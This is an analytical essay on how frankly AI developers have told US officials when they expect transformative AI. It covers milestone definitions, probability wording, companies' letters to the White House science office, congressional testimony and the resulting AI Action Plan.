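# How candidly AI developers should tell governments when they expect transformative AI

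## What would it mean for an AI developer to be candid about timelines?

Some companies that build the most capable AI systems believe that AI able to do most human intellectual work may arrive within a few years. Anthropic told the US government so in 2025, and researchers at Google DeepMind called it plausible by 2030. Such a forecast is called a timeline. Officials have good reason to want one, since such systems would affect employment, military power and public finances. Because officials cannot see inside the companies, they depend largely on what developers choose to tell them. A candid developer tells them what it believes, how sure it is, what evidence it has, and what it stands to gain.

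People disagree about whether developers should be that frank. The argument for frankness is mainly that governments need time, since they are slow to hire specialists and slower to pass laws. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, notes that some laboratory leaders expect human-level AI within one to four years. If those leaders are right, governments would have to prepare much faster, and might still not be ready in time. The argument against is that a warning could speed up AI development, because an official who hears "two years" may conclude mainly that China must not get there first. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in its charter that it feared a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Warnings can also damage the speaker's credibility. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's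 chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable. By October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary was complaining of alarmism from people who offered no solutions (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

### A date for what?

A timeline needs a milestone, and three names for it are in common use.

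Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it. He suspected that they had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. Even readers who grasp the scale will have trouble applying the definition, because, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects, it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, instead defines transformative AI by its abilities, as a drop-in replacement for people in every job they can do remotely, including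 AI research. The two definitions could be met years apart, since a system might have the abilities Bowman describes while most employers were still deciding whether to buy it, before it had changed the world enough to meet Open Philanthropy's definition.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but developers' exact definitions differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for a system that does at least as well as 99% of skilled adults at many kinds of non-physical work.

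This looseness had practical consequences in September 2026, when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) describes two responses, neither of which disputed Astra's test scores. The computer scientist Toby Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to call Astra AGI even though it had scored very well on the foundation's reasoning test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the same pattern in a 2023 dispute, when researchers largely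 agreed on what an early model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. A developer that forecasts "AGI by 2027" without defining the term therefore commits itself to very little, because in 2027 it can point to its best model and claim success.

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer in all the ways a person can. It can carry out tasks alone for hours, days or weeks, and its owner can run millions of copies. This definition is more specific and more demanding than most definitions of AGI, though "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is still hard to test.

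The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the 69-year gap to economic deployment and part to wording, which can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Many forecasts have moved earlier since the survey, but forecasters still have to choose a milestone.

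The RAND report separates three events that forecasters often treat as one: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; businesses use it widely; and it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, although software spreads much faster. A labour ministry can often wait for effects to show up in its statistics, but an agency that defends computer networks needs to know when the capability exists, which may be before anyone outside the developer can use it. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

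### One belief, four true sentences

Once the milestone is settled, a forecaster can state the date in several ways. One is the earliest plausible date. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but added that it could take much longer. Another is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has an even chance of being reached. The most informative is a probability by a given year. In 2016, Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI, which would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

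Many public statements take none of these forms. Shah and colleagues called themselves "highly uncertain" and found arrival by 2030 "plausible". Amodei wrote in January 2026 of a "decent chance" in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. One reader will take "decent chance" to mean 20% and another will take it to mean 50%, and neither can check which figure Amodei had in mind.

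Suppose that in January 2026 a developer thinks transformative AI, in Bowman's sense, has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2031 and 80% by the end of 2040. The remaining 20% covers the chance that it arrives after 2040 or never arrives. The developer could tell a US official any of four things without saying anything false.

| What the developer says | Why it is true | What the official may conclude |
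| --- | --- | --- |
| "As soon as 2027" | There is a real chance of arrival by then | This is an emergency, and staff and money have to move now. (Or: this is a sales pitch.) |
| "Around 2031" | 2031 is the median | There are five years left, so ordinary budgets and the next administration can handle it |
| "Probably not before 2029" | The chance by the end of 2028 is about 27%, if the odds rise evenly from 2027 to 2031 | It will come after this presidential term, which ends in January 2029 |
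| "One chance in five by 2027" | This is the developer's own figure | It is a contingency to plan for, though it probably won't happen that soon |

The phrase "as soon as" implies no minimum probability, so a developer could use it whether it put the chance at 2% or 60%. Yet this is the wording that spreads most easily. In November 2026, for example, a headline in the defence press said superintelligent AI could arrive "as soon as next year" (Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*).

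"Around 2031" has the opposite fault, because it sounds like a narrow estimate. An official who plans for 2031 has prepared for only one part of a very wide range. If the cumulative probability rises evenly between the stated dates, the chance of arrival from 2030 through 2032 is only about 18%, slightly less than the chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

"One chance in five" is the most useful of the four because an official can weigh it against the cost of preparing. If being unprepared would cost ten times as much as preparing, and preparing would prevent the whole loss, then preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. But the official still wouldn't know the probability for 2028 or 2035.

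The developer's wording also affects how officials judge the forecast later. Suppose 2027 ends without transformative AI. An official who remembers "as soon as 2027" will probably consider the forecast a false alarm, although the developer had put the chance of this outcome at 80%. An official who heard "one chance in five" has no reason to think so, though the outcome doesn't prove that the figure was right.

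None of this comes from a lack of space. The whole belief fits into a single sentence with three percentages and three dates.

### What candour consists of

Candour has five parts: what the developer believes, how surely, on what evidence, with what interest, and whether every audience hears the same thing.

A company's beliefs are not always clear. When Brockman announced the AGI era, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reported. Bowman published a playbook listing what a developer should do as transformative AI approaches. In it he assumed that such AI, if possible at all, would probably come this decade, but he warned that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few of the playbook's major points. A forecast to government should therefore name the people who hold it and indicate how far their colleagues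 differ.

To convey how sure it is, a developer needs to give probabilities and explain how firm they are. A 20% estimate that has held steady for two years deserves different treatment from one that was 5% last month.

Developers have better evidence than officials because they see models months before release. OpenAI, for example, slowed the release of Astra after determining that its hacking abilities could reach the threshold the company labels "critical". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that pre-release review is voluntary in the United States and that Europe has none. Officials therefore often learn of coming models when an executive offers to tell them. Altman planned such a briefing for the administration and lawmakers in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of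 AI Models* (2026).

Developers also know how much their own AI speeds up their research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put the share of programming for Anthropic's products that AI does at 90%, but that figure is a poor guide to the pace of research, so outsiders can only guess at the speedup. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden jumps in capability, and they think the laboratories are best placed to track it. Developers know their own spending plans too, which are in effect forecasts that they are backing with money.

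This inside knowledge is much better evidence about next year than about 2035. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions about timelines from the same data. A candid developer would therefore separate what it has measured from what it extrapolates.

A company's interests can favor either an early or a late forecast. Predicting a near date helps it raise money and argue for faster power-plant permits, while predicting a distant one may keep regulators away. Amodei conceded in 2024 that AI companies praising their technology can come across as propagandists, and gave this as a reason to say less about the benefits. If a company discloses its interests, officials can better judge whether its forecast is likely to be too early or too late, although disclosure doesn't remove those interests.

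The last part of candor is consistency across audiences. The invented developer could tell investors "as soon as 2027" and a Senate committee "around 2031". Both statements are true, and only someone who compared them could detect the problem.

These parts help distinguish three failures that people tend to treat as one. A developer lies when it asserts what it does not believe. The invented developer would be lying if it told the committee that it expected nothing before 2040. A developer practises selective emphasis when it chooses whichever of several true statements will produce the reaction it wants. A fair test is whether the official would change plans on seeing the full set of probabilities. Silence is harder to judge. A company may have decent reasons for it, such as security or trade secrets, and it has no duty to tell the government every passing hunch. But silence misleads when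 people still rely on an earlier statement. If the developer said "around 2031" last year and has since moved its median to 2028 because of a new model, the official is relying on a forecast the developer no longer believes.

Hedges can also be lost with no intent to mislead. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* repeated the warning in Google DeepMind's paper that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, but left out the authors' statement that they were highly uncertain. Something similar happened within Anthropic's own communications. Its 2025 recommendations to the White House said that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and cited *Machines of Loving Grace*, which had given 2026 as the earliest date. Anthropic may have grown more confident in the months between, and it did point to its newer models as further evidence. But an official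 who read only the recommendations could not have known that the essay allowed for a much longer wait.

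## What have developers told the US government?

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what should go into the AI Action Plan, the new administration's policy plan for AI. OSTP wanted policy proposals, which a company could provide in full without forecasting anything. Three leading developers replied within about a week of one another, so their letters show how much each volunteered about timelines to the same readers. Anthropic (2025) wrote on 6 March and gave a date. OpenAI's reply of 13 March, from its vice president for global affairs (Lehane, 2025), mentions AGI several times without giving a date. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions AGI once, on the tenth of its twelve pages.

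| | Anthropic, 6 March | Lehane for OpenAI, 13 March | Google, 13 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and "will be built during this Administration" | The US AI sector "approaches" AGI | There is "progress toward" AGI |
| Definition of the milestone | Four abilities | None | None |
| Evidence of progress | Research trends; tests of how far its own model could help with biological weapons | Falling prices; computers beat people on new benchmarks ever sooner | The computing needed for training has doubled every six months |
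| Date an official might plan around | 2027, for 50 gigawatts of new power | 2030, by which China means to lead in AI | 2026, for growth in data-centre power demand |
| Main requests | Government testing of models, tighter chip exports, power | Relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work, infrastructure | Power, freedom to train on copyrighted work, one federal framework in place of many state laws |

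### Anthropic's date, in three wordings

Anthropic was more careful in the letter than in the web post that announced it. The unqualified statement that powerful AI "will emerge" in late 2026 or early 2027 comes from the post, where Anthropic credited it to *Machines of Loving Grace*. In that essay, Amodei gave his own view of the timing in one sentence. He acknowledged that many people doubted powerful AI would come soon and some doubted it would ever come, then asked readers to set the matter aside and assume it would arrive "reasonably soon".

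| Document | Wording | Room for a later date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | Unlimited: he added that it could take much longer |
| Anthropic's letter to OSTP, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Open in this sentence, though another sentence rules out anything after January 2029 |
| Anthropic's web post, March 2025 | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | None |

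The essay gives an earliest date, which almost nothing could refute. The post makes a prediction that will be wrong if powerful AI hasn't arrived by spring 2027. The letter falls somewhere between them. Anthropic put two dates after "as soon as", which normally introduces one, so a reader could take the phrase to mean either an earliest date or a window.

When the essay came out, the technology news site The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* read its sentence on timing as an admission that Amodei had no clear timeline. Five months later, Anthropic was citing the essay as the source of an expected date. If Anthropic had grown more confident, the honest course was to attribute the date to its newest models or to a change of mind. In summarizing the companies' submissions, the newsletter Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* quoted the firmer sentence from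 the post and left out the more cautious one that OSTP had received.

The milestone changed along with the date. Anthropic took three of the four parts of the letter's definition more or less from Amodei's essay: full use of a computer, independent work for hours, days or weeks, and control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. The fourth part is intellect that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, whereas Amodei had specified something smarter. He had also specified more skill with a computer than the most capable people have, and millions of copies that work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and divide up projects as colleagues would. The letter leaves out the copies and the speed but keeps his image of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is hard to make sense of without them. A single system that reached Nobel level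 slowly and at great expense would meet all four of the letter's conditions, but it would be a much smaller event than the one in the essay. An easier milestone justifies an earlier date, but Anthropic did not mention that it had made the milestone easier, and it referred readers to the essay for a fuller account.

The letter makes its boldest claim about timing in the introduction, before the definition: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." Combined with the earliest date of late 2026, this limits the forecast to a little over two years, ending in January 2029, and rules out Amodei's "much longer". Anthropic repeated the claim in its conclusion, but softened it with "we believe" and applied it to "extremely powerful AI technology", a phrase it never defined. The original sentence may have appealed to its drafter because it made the subject this president's responsibility.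 An official needs a contingency plan if the technology could arrive as soon as late 2026, but a programme if it will arrive before January 2029. The letter makes both claims and gives no probability that would help an official choose between them.

Anthropic gave stronger evidence about danger than about timing. For the date, it cited "current research trajectories" and gave no figures. It also reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become more capable of helping with some aspects of biological weapons development. Its own testers had found this, and voluntary exercises with the American and British government institutes for AI safety had confirmed it. Anthropic expected dramatic advances in areas such as biological weapons and hacking over the next two to four years. That gives another window, from 2027 to 2029, but for particular abilities rather than powerful AI as a whole.

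Anthropic used the date to argue that the government should act quickly. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the body in the Commerce Department that tested models with the companies' consent, and to give the government the classified computing and specialists it needed to examine any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It wrote that the government should require developers "like Anthropic" to test for critical national security risks if evidence of them emerged. It also wanted export controls on the H20, a chip designed for sale to China, and wanted countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements against it before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Finally, it proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of additional power for the AI industry by 2027, about the output of fifty large nuclear reactors, because it projected that training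 a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by then.

These requests depend on the forecast to different degrees. A testing team takes years to assemble, so a near date is a reason to start at once. The same is true of the less prominent requests, such as new census questions about AI use and a study of how AI might change the tax base. The forecast supports the power target less well, because electricity that becomes available in 2027 cannot train a system that arrives in late 2026, though it could help run one. Anthropic would want cheap power, federal customers and restrictions on Chinese competitors even if it expected powerful AI in 2037. It did not explain in the letter what it stood to gain from any of these requests.

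### The letters without a date

OpenAI's letter contains a lot of evidence that AI is improving quickly. Lehane reported that the price of a given level of ability falls about tenfold every year. He also wrote that computers once typically needed 20 years to beat people on a new benchmark, later needed five, and now need one or two, and that OpenAI saw no reason for the advances to stop in the near future. An official could try to extrapolate from these trends to AGI, but Lehane did not, and he gave no date for it. He left AGI undefined, and the verb "approaches" would be as true of an arrival in 2027 as of one in 2045. The only timeframe he gave for AI's benefits was that it could raise productivity significantly "over the next decade", which sounds gradual. He mentioned 2030 repeatedly, but as the year by which the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States.

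In the letter, OpenAI also offered to keep officials informed about risks and new abilities as part of a bargain. It suggested a voluntary partnership, under the Commerce Department, in which companies would give the government "learnings and access". In return, the companies would get liability protections and relief from the AI bills then before state legislatures, of which Lehane counted 781.

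Google told OSTP even less about the future. It opened the body of its letter by complaining that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", and devoted most of the rest to electricity, export rules, copyright, patents, state laws and government purchasing. AGI comes up only in a passage on technical standards, where Google cites progress towards it as one reason for the government to identify dangerous abilities and work with industry on safeguards. Google's public summary of the letter doesn't mention AGI. The next month, researchers at Google DeepMind published their safety paper, in which they said AGI was plausible by 2030. Such a paper takes months to write, so people inside the company must already have held that view when Google sent the letter.

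Google could have included its researchers' view in one sentence, labelled as a guess, when it wrote to an office that was drafting the national plan for AI. It did have reasonable grounds for leaving the view out, since the researchers had hedged it and a company need not adopt its scientists' guesses as corporate policy. The two companies differed in the same way on disclosure in general. Anthropic told OSTP it was essential for the administration to find ways to get AI companies to share more about how they develop and test their models. Google urged the government to oppose mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help people get around a model's protections, and argued that overly broad requirements in Europe and elsewhere brought little public benefit.

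### Did OpenAI's letter hide what its leaders expected?

Transformer argued that no one who read the letter would get "an accurate impression of what OpenAI leadership actually thinks is coming". It believed the leadership expected an extremely disruptive and dangerous technology within a couple of years. It also complained that the five-page introduction never mentioned the risks of AI.

That complaint is slightly too strong. Lehane did describe dangers in the introduction, but only those of Chinese AI. He wrote, for instance, that Beijing could manipulate models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that those models more readily explained how to commit identity fraud. The introduction doesn't mention the risks of OpenAI's own technology. Transformer gave better evidence for its charge later in the same issue, where it quoted OpenAI's chief people officer, Julia Villagra. She believed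 that society was about to be massively transformed, and that there was "a very real possibility" that this would be destabilising if people were not prepared. Lehane had told a reporter that the biggest risk of AI might be missing out on the opportunity, and of these two views, only his appeared in the letter to officials.

An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied on Twitter that he thought his colleagues were "crafting their communication to the audience", and that OpenAI had to do the hard work of dealing with the White House and finding out what it would be receptive to. He also pointed out, correctly, that the document mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though it does so in a proposal for sharing threat intelligence.

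Roon was defending the letter, but he conceded most of the charge. If OpenAI chose its content according to what the White House would welcome, the letter is better evidence of what the White House wanted to hear than of what OpenAI believed. There would be nothing wrong with making the same forecast in patriotic language, but changing the date changes the forecast itself. An official who expects a decade of rising productivity will plan differently from one who expects AGI before January 2029, which is what OpenAI's chief executive was forecasting at the time.

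Altman had already told the president-elect that the technology industry would achieve AGI during the Trump administration, according to The Japan Times (2025), which relied on three people familiar with the conversation. He and Trump spoke by telephone for 25 minutes a few days before the inauguration. Transformer's charge therefore needs narrowing on timing. OpenAI gave Trump its forecast about eight weeks before the letter, then left it out of the letter itself, which his staff would work from and outsiders could read. The call doesn't affect the rest of the charge, about disruption and danger.

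### What Altman said in person

The call shows how a forecast can reach government as part of a sales pitch. Altman was preparing to announce Stargate, a $500 billion investment in data centres, and The Japan Times described him as appealing to Trump's love of a big story and a big deal. The people who recounted the call did not report him attaching any probability or reservation to the date.

The same month, Altman arranged a private briefing in Washington for 30 January. Beforehand, the Axios column *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* raised expectations considerably. It reported that a top company, possibly OpenAI, would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" able to do complex human work, that progress at the leading companies had recently exceeded projections, and that several OpenAI employees were telling friends they were excited and frightened. It also warned that AI investors have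 reasons to exaggerate small advances, and quoted a sceptical tweet by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who complained of vague hype on social media and noted that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. Altman's call to Trump and Brown's tweet were probably within about a week of each other.

The event seems to have been a product demonstration. Axios' *Altman gives AI show-and-tell to D.C. power players* (2025) placed Altman and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, in Washington that day. The fullest description is second-hand, from *The AI Deep State?* in The New American, a conservative magazine hostile to OpenAI. It relayed Axios' reporting that Altman had shown policymakers an AI agent that completes real-world tasks by itself. The audience included Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, and Senator Mike Rounds. Altman talked about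 efficiency and guessed that tools like this one would make up a single-digit percentage of the economic value OpenAI would bring to the United States. This implies that he expected far more valuable systems to follow, but the only date in the account is for the agent's release, in the first quarter of 2025. The meeting was off the record, so Altman may have given the officials a timeline for AGI that never became public.

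On 8 May 2025, Sam Altman publicly told the Senate commerce committee that OpenAI was "confident that we'll reach that milestone during President Trump's time in office", referring to AGI (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). He acknowledged that the term is weakly defined and explained it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". OpenAI's charter has a stricter definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Altman did not point out the difference, and his stated confidence applies only to the looser definition.

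Altman did compare his forecast with an earlier one for the senators. In 2016 his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a hearing chaired by Senator Ted Cruz that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away, or between 2026 and 2116. Altman's forecast is compatible with Brockman's, because January 2029 falls near the start of that range. But Brockman's range was too wide for Congress to act on in any specific way. Altman gave a deadline instead, though he attached no probability to it.

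Altman's forecasts for individual years were more informative. He said that in 2025 OpenAI "will" release tools that handle sophisticated software engineering, and agents that can book a doctor's appointment or help to run a business. In 2026 AI "may" bring a wave of scientific breakthroughs by designing experiments, and in 2027 robots "could" take over routine physical tasks. His certainty falls with each year, as it should, and a committee could check each forecast when its year ended. Oddly, he was more confident about his largest forecast, AGI by January 2029, than about robots doing chores in 2027, perhaps only because he thinks software is easier than machinery. The yearly forecasts also describe a rather gentle future, in which "super assistants" work alongside doctors and scientists. He was brief about danger, saying that AGI will create new risk areas, that OpenAI tests its models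 relentlessly, and that the good will outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". After May 2025 nobody could accuse OpenAI of hiding its date from the public, but Transformer's complaint about the disruption its leaders expected still had some force.

### Five timelines in a hundred minutes

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified on 25 June 2025 before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". "Buildable" is weaker than anything Anthropic had written in March, because the forecast would be correct if a company knew how to build such a system by then, even if no one had built it.

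Clark read the sentence aloud at the start of the hearing. Then members began to ask questions, and the official transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records four more versions:

- Darin LaHood asked whether there was a middle ground on suspending state AI laws. Clark answered that extremely powerful systems would be built in the next 18 months or so, and that the end of 2026 "is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive".
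- Seth Moulton was worried about stopping states from regulating. Clark agreed that Congress should keep its options open, because very powerful systems would be built "in single-digit years".
- Jill Tokuda asked whether companies like Anthropic should help to pay for the infrastructure they rely on, and brought up Amodei's idea of a tax on AI revenues. Clark replied that if Anthropic was right and such systems were built "in several years", society would have to look at the changes they caused with fresh eyes. It would need to be ready for that conversation "in 3 or 4 years or so".
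- Ro Khanna asked when the government needed standard safety tests. Clark's answer was within a year, because the timelines he had spoken about were that powerful AI "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027".

None of these strictly contradicts the others. Eighteen months is a single-digit number of years, and people choose their words less carefully when answering questions aloud than when writing a letter. Still, a member planning from the hearing could have written down anything from 18 months to nine years. By the end, "could be buildable" had also become "arrives", and Clark presented the stronger word as what he had been telling members all along.

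Clark's two timelines may be consistent, though the difference between them could look self-serving. He gave a close date when he wanted Congress to act and a later one when a member asked what the companies should contribute. If powerful AI exists by early 2027 and takes a year or two to affect the economy, the conversation about taxes and burdens would fall in 2028 or 2029, three or four years after the hearing. Clark may have had this distinction between a capability and its effects in mind, but he never explained it to the members.

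Clark's answer to Khanna is the most useful of the five because it links his forecast to a deadline for tests. He wanted them by about June 2026, around six months before he expected powerful AI. But he thought it was too early to decide whether testing should be mandatory, and wanted to settle the tests first. On that timeline, Congress would have about half a year to debate and pass a law.

The other two witnesses were less certain. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, said nobody knew when AGI might arrive, though he reported what he called a San Francisco consensus that it could come sooner than anyone was ready for. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, thought it difficult or impossible to predict how AI would develop. Clark, the only one of the three with access to unreleased models, gave definite dates, and no member asked him how likely those dates were.

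He did bring evidence of the kind that outsiders rarely see, but he attached it to a different argument. In an addendum about DeepSeek, Clark reported how well various models did when Anthropic's testers told them to speed up the training of another AI model:

| Who did the task | Speedup in training |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, updated May 2025 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6, October 2024 | 26.25% |
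| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 200% |
| Experienced human engineer | 400% |

He used the figures to show that the Chinese models lagged. They also show that Anthropic's own models went from 26% to 200% in well under a year, reaching half of what the human engineer achieved. A good score on this one task does not mean that a model can do research, but the task directly measures AI's ability to help build AI, which would speed the arrival of powerful AI more than almost anything else. When Nathaniel Moran asked at the hearing about AI systems that carry out their own research and development, Clark talked about the need to watch China and solve the safety problems, but did not mention the figures. Members could have learnt more from that addendum than from all five dates about why Anthropic expected powerful AI so soon.

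Congress also heard developers' forecasts second-hand. In testimony to a House subcommittee, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quoted Amodei on when AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen". "Most likely" is stronger than "could" but weaker than "will". CSET itself argued that the government has a critical interest in understanding and monitoring what is being built inside the leading companies, and a chief executive's public remarks are a poor substitute for that.

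In its own appearances, Anthropic usually used the date to support another point. Clark's first recommendation in June was to strengthen chip export controls. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified for the company in the Senate that if his listeners remembered one thing, it should be that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China could catch up.

### The forecasts in 2026

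In January 2026, when the earliest date in Anthropic's letter was less than a year away, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Fortune (2026), he urged policymakers and the industry to wake up to a possible national security threat without equal in a century. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", but could also be "considerably further out", restoring a reservation that Anthropic had dropped in its web post. This reservation is hard to reconcile with the letter's assurance that powerful AI would be built by January 2029, unless "considerably further" means no more than three years. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that there was a "very strong chance" of powerful AI in the next few years, which suggests that his belief may have changed less than his wording.

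In October 2024, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", which was then between one and a little over two years away. Fifteen months later, he wrote that it was still at least one to two years away, which moved the earliest date to about 2027. He introduced the new estimate with the words "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", as though it had not changed. A slip of a year is small for a forecast this uncertain, and it might be perfectly reasonable. But readers could see it only by comparing the two essays, and an official who had planned around late 2026 would have wanted to know.

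This time he gave a measurement along with the date, which lets readers compare the forecast with what models could already do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had recently found that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person about four hours, with a 50% success rate. The letter to OSTP had defined powerful AI as able to work alone for "hours, days, or even weeks". At that success rate, Anthropic's best model was at the lower end of that range in January 2026.

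OpenAI's statements changed during the year. Altman planned a private briefing for July, and in September Brockman announced the AGI era, more than two years before the deadline Altman had given the Senate. Whether Altman's forecast was correct depends on the definition of AGI. GPT-6 Astra fit the description he gave the senators, "human level, in many fields", much better than it fit the charter's stricter definition. By then Altman had dismissed the term "AGI", which he had used sixteen months earlier to give Congress a deadline.

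## How did officials respond?

The Trump administration replied to the developers' letters in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan* (The White House, 2025), 23 pages of recommendations to federal agencies. The plan does not mention AGI or give a date by which AI might reach any particular level of ability. Its closest equivalent to a timeline is a statement on the second-to-last page that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future".

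The officials promised Americans an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". Open Philanthropy had also used the comparison with an industrial revolution to define transformative AI. But the officials had in mind a different kind of system from the one Amodei and Bowman describe. They wrote that AI would help workers by "complementing their work—not replacing it", whereas Bowman had in mind a drop-in replacement for workers. They also thought slow adoption by large organisations was the main limit on AI, more than any shortage of capable models.

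### What the White House took from the letters

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains | The White House's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More electricity | All three developers in some form; Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Faster permits, federal land for data centres, a stronger grid; no target and no year | US generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built rapidly |
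| Government testing of models | Anthropic; OpenAI, in exchange for legal protections | Tests for national security risks, in partnership with developers; recruitment of AI researchers | New risks may come soon, and American models preview what adversaries will have |
| Data on AI's economic effects | Anthropic, which wanted new census questions and a study of the tax base | Analysis of data that agencies already collect; a research hub to plan for a range of outcomes; nothing on the tax base | AI will change work in every industry |
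| Tighter chip exports | Anthropic | Location checks, stricter enforcement, new controls on parts of chipmaking equipment; nothing on the H20 | Adversaries should not get advanced computing power |
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding | AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy" |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Nothing | None |
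| More disclosure by developers | Anthropic | No requirement | None |

Most of what the White House adopted would make sense whether powerful AI was two years away or twenty. It left out the proposals that depended on powerful AI arriving soon, such as Anthropic's power target for 2027. Testing is a partial exception, because officials justified it with something resembling a forecast. They listed cyberattacks and biological weapons among the coming risks, and Anthropic had predicted dramatic advances in both.

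The overlap is weak evidence that the letters had any influence. Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, more than six weeks before Anthropic wrote, so he had little need for a developer's advice to build power plants.

Anthropic compared the plan with its own letter on the day the White House published it, and was mostly pleased. It welcomed the measures on energy, federal purchasing and testing, but wanted more on transparency and objected to the administration's recent decision to let Nvidia's H20 chips go to China after all. Anthropic concluded that the two documents showed "a shared understanding of AI's transformative potential". That was a generous reading, because the White House had accepted much of what Anthropic had recommended without accepting the company's expectations about powerful AI. Both sides wanted research into how AI models work internally, for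 example, but Anthropic wanted it to help society deal with powerful AI, while the officials wrote that the armed forces would find it hard to use unpredictable systems.

Anthropic did not mention that its date was missing from the plan, and it had also stopped using that date. In March it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", but in July it wrote only that such systems were going to arrive "in the coming years".

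### Belief without a plan

Some officials had already accepted a short timeline. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, discussed it with Ezra Klein of the New York Times in a March 2025 interview, excerpted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*. Buchanan described the Biden administration's work as a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. Klein was frustrated that so little had followed from the short timeline. He asked why, if perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, nearly everything the administration had done was voluntary and nobody could explain what to do next apart from controlling chip exports.

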